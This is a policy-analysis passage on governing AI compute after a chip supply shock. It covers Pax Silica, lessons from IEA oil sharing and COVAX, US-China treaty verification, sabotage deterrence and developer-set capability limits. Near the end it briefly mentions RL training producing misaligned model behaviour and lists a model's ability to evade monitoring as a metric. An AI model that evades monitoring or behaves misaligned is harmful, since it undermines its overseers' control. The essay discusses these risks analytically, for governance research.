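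For a country worried about access, the important part of the Pax Silica declaration is its promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". The full text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, doesn't specify how much access, to which models, or what happens in a shortage. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that adds no new chip policy. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, considers Pax Silica the best group available for the purpose but found few tangible results.

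Members may have to give up some of the leverage that comes from being able to turn to either the US or China. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter under which 35 partner countries couldn't also belong to China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan had joined both. In exchange, the countries would get a promise to "endeavor".

On 15 November, ten members signed another declaration in San Francisco. It sets up five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security and resilience, but doesn't specify how governments will carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department also wants to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about 0.4% of what TSMC planned to invest in 2026. The money could help a mine or a small supplier but wouldn't replace a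 lost chip factory. The working groups may be more useful if they write rules for sharing compute in a shortage. Two precedents could inform those rules.

### Sharing oil after 1973

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. Oil companies rerouted their tankers, so the two countries lost about as much as other importers. When Prime Minister Edward Heath asked BP to put Britain first, the company refused, even though the British government owned nearly half of it.

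The following year, 16 oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to make sharing oil in a shortage a rule. Members must hold stocks, equal to 60 days of net imports at first and 90 days later. Each member must cut consumption by 7% if the group loses 7% of its supply, and by 10% if the group loses 12%. Members then draw on their stocks, and those with more than their fair share of oil pass some to those with less. A single country that loses more than 7% of its supply can also claim help with the loss above 7%. Sharing starts once the agency's staff find that the losses are large enough, unless members vote to stop it.

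The agency never formally activated this system in its first half-century, even when Sweden asked for help during the 1979 crisis. The price of oil more than doubled during that crisis as countries competed to buy. The stocks have been more useful. Members released them together in 1991, 2005 and 2011, and in 2022 they released about 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine. It proved easier to get governments to sell from a reserve they had already filled than to make them give up supplies in an emergency.

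### Sharing vaccines through COVAX

The World Health Organization and two vaccine funds, Gavi and CEPI, launched COVAX in 2020 to share Covid-19 vaccines. Under the plan, richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer economies. COVAX would distribute doses roughly in proportion to population until each country had enough for 20% of its people, and then by need.

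Rich members of COVAX could also buy vaccines directly from manufacturers, and many had done so before COVAX had raised enough money to place large orders. COVAX relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government restricted exports, and shipments to COVAX didn't resume until November. COVAX had a contract and had paid in advance, but the Indian government could still block the shipments because the factory was in India.

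COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than 1 billion. By the time it closed in 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion to 146 economies. It saved many lives, but poor countries got most of their vaccines after rich ones had what they needed.

### How compute differs

| | Oil | Vaccines | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What use does | Burns it | Uses up the dose, but protection lasts for a time | Leaves the chip working for years |
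| What storage does | Little harm for years | Doses expire | Chips fall behind newer ones |
| When rich buyers have enough | When they can run their cars and factories | When their people have had their doses | No clear limit |
| What the supplier can do after delivery | Nothing | Nothing | End a service at once, but not take back chips or weights |

Stockpiles suit oil better than chips. A country that loses 7% of its oil imports can cover the loss for three and a half years with stocks equal to 90 days of imports. A 90-day stock of chips would last only 100 days if the country lost 90% of its deliveries. The chips would also have sat unused in a warehouse while people needed them. A sensible reserve would be working data centres that sell computing time in normal years and give priority to hospitals, utilities and other essential users in an emergency.

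COVAX's poorer members eventually benefited because rich countries had more vaccine than they needed. AI developers could probably use every chip they had, if only for research, so countries that waited for a surplus might have to wait until the chip factories recovered. But compute is much easier to share than oil or vaccines. A data centre can serve a user on another continent within seconds, and its owner can lend a few hours of computing without giving up the chips.

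A compute-sharing agreement modelled on the International Energy Agency (IEA) could require members to pass on a share of their chip time once deliveries fell below a set level. If the five largest American owners gave up 5% of the compute they held at the end of 2025, partners would get about 710,000 H100-equivalents, more than SpaceXAI was using then. The United States would need a reason to agree. It joined the IEA after the 1973 oil embargo showed that it was vulnerable too, and it now depends on Taiwan for chips and on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for much of what goes into making them. Those countries could promise to keep supplying American factories in return for a share of compute. Congress would have to write the sharing into law, because otherwise a single export order could end it, much as India's halted vaccine supplies to COVAX.

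## Agreements among the few states that keep frontier compute

The United States could share compute with its partners without China's agreement, but it could not slow AI development for long without it, because Chinese developers would catch up. Lifland thinks that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A supply shock would make a deal between the United States and China easier to design and check, since few others could build frontier AI and there would be few new chips to hide. But each chip would be worth more, and the shock might come from a conflict between the countries that had to agree.

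### Fewer parties and fewer new chips

Two states that sign an agreement only have to check each other, but if ten sign, each has to check nine others, for a total of 90 checks. States that stay outside are a bigger problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together and ignored everyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. After a shock it would need longer, since it couldn't buy the chips.

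Both sides would also have a fair idea of how many chips existed. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that fewer companies make AI chips than make nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The chipmakers' sales records would show roughly how many chips they had made and who first bought them.

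After a shock, a state would struggle to cheat by diverting new chips, because there would be fewer to divert. In the earlier example, a stock of 100 units gains 210 in a normal year and 21 after a shock. Secretly diverting 5% of the new chips would yield about ten units in the normal year and about one after the shock.

Chips hidden before the shock would matter more, however. If a state left five units out of its first declaration, they would make up 4% of the world's stock two years later (5 of 121), compared with 0.6% without a shock (5 of 900). Epoch AI thinks smuggling into China may be significant, so American negotiators would probably worry most about whether the first declaration was complete.

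### Why both sides would give up less

Giving up compute is a bigger concession in a shortage because the compute takes longer to replace. At 210 new units a year, a government could replace ten units in two and a half weeks. After the shock, it would need almost six months.

The two sides would also start with very unequal amounts of compute. The five largest American owners have about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies together. If both countries cut their compute by a quarter, the ratio would stay the same, so Beijing would be agreeing to remain far behind. If both accepted a ceiling of 2 million H100-equivalents, the American companies would have to switch off about 86% of their compute, while Chinese companies could double theirs. Neither deal looks acceptable to both sides, so a compromise would probably have to include something else, such as tariffs or chip exports.

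Each side's willingness to make a deal would also depend on who was gaining an advantage. If China kept making its own chips while the United States waited for Taiwan to recover, Washington would want a deal quickly and Beijing would do better to wait. If the Arizona fabs recovered first, their positions would reverse. Whoever restored production first could build a large lead before the other recovered, so each would suspect the other of negotiating to gain time.

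If a war or blockade had caused the shock, there might be no negotiations. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, a year into its invasion of Ukraine, though it wasn't fighting the United States directly. A frightening crisis can also push rivals to negotiate. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a ban on most nuclear tests. But neither agreement required foreign inspectors on anyone's territory, and a compute treaty probably would.

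### How one state could check another's chips

Ansari sorts 20 hardware tools for monitoring, verification and enforcement into four levels of readiness. Some can be deployed now. Near-term tools need engineering but no fundamental research, plausible ones need research and have no working prototype, and speculative ones have no clear route to being built. The tools that treaties need most are the least mature, including meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and limits enforced by the hardware.

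Inspectors would therefore have to start with simpler methods. Each state would declare its data centres, the number and type of chips in each, and who owned them. The other state would compare this declaration with sales records, electricity use, infrared images and its own intelligence. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal called Plan A, say that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that states could declare.

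The remaining 1% is still a lot of compute. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, 1% is 200,000, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks at 40% of their rated speed. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less training compute than that. The main protection is that these chips are scattered, and anyone who gathered them in one place would need a large data centre of the kind inspectors look for.

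The next step is to track the chips. Belfield proposes a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique number and records every owner, with random audits. States would have to report sales and moves, and inspectors would want to watch chips being destroyed rather than accept an owner's claim to have scrapped them.

Inspectors would then visit sites to check that the registered chips were there, and a random sample would be enough. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99^300). Belfield also describes a remote check, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to random chips. A chip that responds too late may be busy with an undeclared training run.

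Checking what the chips are doing is the hardest step. Scher and colleagues would begin by distinguishing inference on existing models from training new ones. Existing classifiers may miss training that a state has disguised. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction harder, because a model in training generates huge numbers of trial answers, which can look much like serving customers.

Meters in the chips would help. One design spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip that each stop working without a valid licence. Ansari calculates that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a single guarded processor between the chip and the outside world. It is easier to protect, but an attacker has to defeat only that processor. Most chips in use after a shock would not have either kind of meter.

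Ansari argues that treaty hardware needs only to reveal tampering, not prevent it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply. That goal is more realistic, but a treaty made during a shortage would still depend heavily on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies in its first years.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might try to gain dominance by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it lost control of the AI, it would endanger everyone, and if it kept control, it would threaten its rivals' survival. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project by secretly degrading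 a training run, hacking a data centre or even bombing it. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers can sabotage each other's projects easily enough that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes their situation. They want states to keep it stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and making those data centres more transparent.

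A shock would make the threat more serious, because the victim couldn't quickly replace its chips. It would also make an attack more tempting, since one success could set a rival back for years. The same data centres would probably serve hospitals and banks with no alternative, so the victim might treat it as an attack on its whole economy. When there are few data centres, attackers know which sites to target, but owners can also guard each one more heavily.

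The threat would also be unequal. If each side destroyed 500,000 of the other's H100-equivalents, Chinese companies would lose about half of their compute, while the five American owners would lose less than 4% of theirs. To destroy as large a share, China would have to attack many more sites.

There are good reasons to doubt that such deterrence would work. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, an AI project advances gradually, and nobody has agreed when it becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues include both defining escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that technical fixes can't solve. A chip freeze would make monitoring harder. A huge new data centre is normally a warning sign, but if nobody is building any, progress comes from algorithms, which satellites can't detect.

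Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. Even if the attacker destroyed the chips, the developer might have copies of the weights elsewhere, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country may also not be credible. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

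Their strategy has two other parts. One is nonproliferation, meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. A shock would make chips easier to track, but it would also give groups that can't train a model more reason to steal model weights. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Another proposal is for countries to make AI chips at home, so that a crisis in Taiwan can't cut off their supply. This is sensible insurance before a shock. During a shock, though, the first new fab could determine who leads in AI for years, and a rival willing to sabotage a data centre might well sabotage the fab instead.

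### Three designs and what they assume about compute

Belfield proposes four institutions. Governments would regulate training runs above a compute threshold, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would monitor their rules. Only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips, under an agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint project. In each case, the main reason to take part is access to chips.

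Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and says that the case for the four institutions would be much weaker otherwise. The paper envisages a training run in 2030 that uses tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. A shock would rule out such a run and leave few new chips to reward members with, although the holders could offer time in existing data centres instead. Belfield gives 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for closer scrutiny, which already looks too high given what McCandlish said about the Claude models of 2026.

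Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover training another model with that much compute. People could keep using existing AI.

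These limits are so low that a shock would do little to enforce them. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do it in a month, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small clusters too. The coalition would also ban research that led towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with runs below the limit. It would use interviews and whistleblowers to detect banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that such an agreement would give up the American lead and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

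Plan A comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else verified the results, and every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim of having "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

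According to the blog post *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Plan A assumes that the most dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce high-end chips. A shock would make this assumption more likely to hold for a few years, though better algorithms would gradually weaken it. But Plan A also aims for many companies and countries to catch up with the leaders, so that none can gain a sudden monopoly. In a shortage, they could catch up only if the leaders gave them compute.

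| Design | Main limit | What it assumes about compute | What a shock would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's four institutions | No advanced chips for countries without certified rules | More compute keeps producing better models | Few new chips to offer as a reward |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 operations | States can find the chips and check their use | Tracking gets easier, but the existing stock could still break the limit many times over |
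| Plan A | A slower pace for all members | Dangerous progress needs large data centres | Tracking gets easier, but those behind lack the chips to catch up |

Lifland would accept either Plan A or the draft by Scher and colleagues. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. A shock would make the pause less convincing, since China couldn't easily tell whether the United States had chosen to pause or lacked chips.

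### Whether a deal would survive the return of supply

During a chip shortage, governments would be reluctant to give up chips they already had, but they would lose little by agreeing to limit future chips while nobody could get any. An agreement made then would therefore probably restrict future growth more than present use. It would be hardest to keep once the factories reopened, because developers would have unused ideas to try and the side that left first might gain a great deal.

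The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an encouraging precedent in some respects. A few powers agreed to limit battleships, which are easy to count, and the United States, Britain and Japan accepted a ratio of 5:5:3. The limits lasted 14 years. But the navies competed to build cruisers instead, and Japan, which resented its smaller share, left at the end of 1936. A compute treaty could fail in the same ways if developers turned to better algorithms and China resented its share of the chips.

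A recovery in chip supply could also make a treaty easier to verify. Developing on-chip meters might take about as long as rebuilding the fabs. If governments paid for this work during the shortage, the new fabs could put meters in every AI chip from the start. If the stock of chips then tripled each year, 70% of it would have meters after one year and more than 90% after two. Even if the stock doubled in the first year, 55% of it would have meters. Meters would therefore spread much faster than in normal times, for which Ansari cites four years.

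Neither side would readily accept a meter designed by the other, especially one that could switch the chip off. They would have to develop it jointly or publish the design for both to inspect. They would also have to agree on the design before the fabs reopened, since every chip made without a meter might stay in use for a decade. If rebuilding spread chipmaking over more countries, inspectors would have more factories to watch than they do today.

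Plan A aims to deter cheating by putting each side's newest computers on territory that the other could reach. A state that broke the deal would risk losing the computers it needed to benefit from cheating. This is similar to deterrence by sabotage, except that both sides arrange it beforehand. It would be easier with new data centres than with existing ones, so the best time to start would be when supply returns.

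A treaty that only froze the number of chips would probably collapse once supply recovered. A treaty that set each side's share of new production in advance and required every chip to be registered at the factory would have a better chance, though both governments would still have to prefer slow progress to winning the AI race.

### Taiwan's chips as a reason for peace

The best time for an agreement may be before any shock. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (September 2026) argues that American dependence on Taiwan gives Washington a reason to preserve stability there. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply partners in Taiwan. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but according to the article, factories in America are unlikely to make a meaningful difference before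 the competition with China reaches a decisive stage. It recommends that Washington make the business case for stability both at home and to Beijing.

The argument is much stronger for Washington than for Beijing. The same article says that China wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit, and that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on domestic companies using overseas chipmakers such as TSMC. Such a ban would reduce the damage that losing TSMC would do to China's AI industry. The better argument for Beijing is the wider economic cost, since Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would reduce China's GDP by 8.9% in the first year.

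The argument from dependence also conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to make chips at home. Doing so would protect the United States from a crisis, but it would gradually weaken this reason for preventing one. A country can hardly choose to stay vulnerable for the sake of peace, so the argument will probably hold only for a limited time.

### Where the US-China talks stand

American and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. Former US officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The Chinese state outlet Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade negotiations.

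When President Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned another exchange by November, according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

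The September statements commit the two governments to exchange views and to keep in touch about incidents. They set no limits on chips or training and require no inspections. The link to trade negotiations could help, because such unequal sides would need something to trade in a compute deal. But it could also let a tariff dispute interrupt safety talks.

The incident channel might be the most valuable part of an agreement in a shock. If a large data centre failed during a crisis over Taiwan, its owner might suspect sabotage. A quick message through the channel would give both governments time to investigate before retaliating, even though it couldn't prove the failure was an accident.

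### Limits that developers agree among themselves

Developers could act sooner than governments. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

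*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Pachocki suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A lower perplexity means a better model. Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.7 gives a perplexity of about 5.5, as if the model were choosing among five or six equally likely next tokens.

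In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. One is that loss misses what models learn from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

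Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the finished model was just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

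Comparing developers is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity scores depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so two companies' scores may not be comparable. OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although its models improved enormously. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful for tracking one company's progress.

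Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would matter even more after a supply shock, because developers that couldn't enlarge their pretraining runs would put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which perplexity doesn't measure. A limit based on perplexity alone could then appear to hold while the models became much more capable.

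Limits on dangerous capabilities would be easier to agree on with so few developers left, but those developers would also be dividing up a market whose customers had no other suppliers. A government would need to check that they were holding back dangerous capabilities and not just keeping prices high. Chinese developers would have to accept the limits too, or the American companies would risk falling behind, as a government that slowed down alone would.
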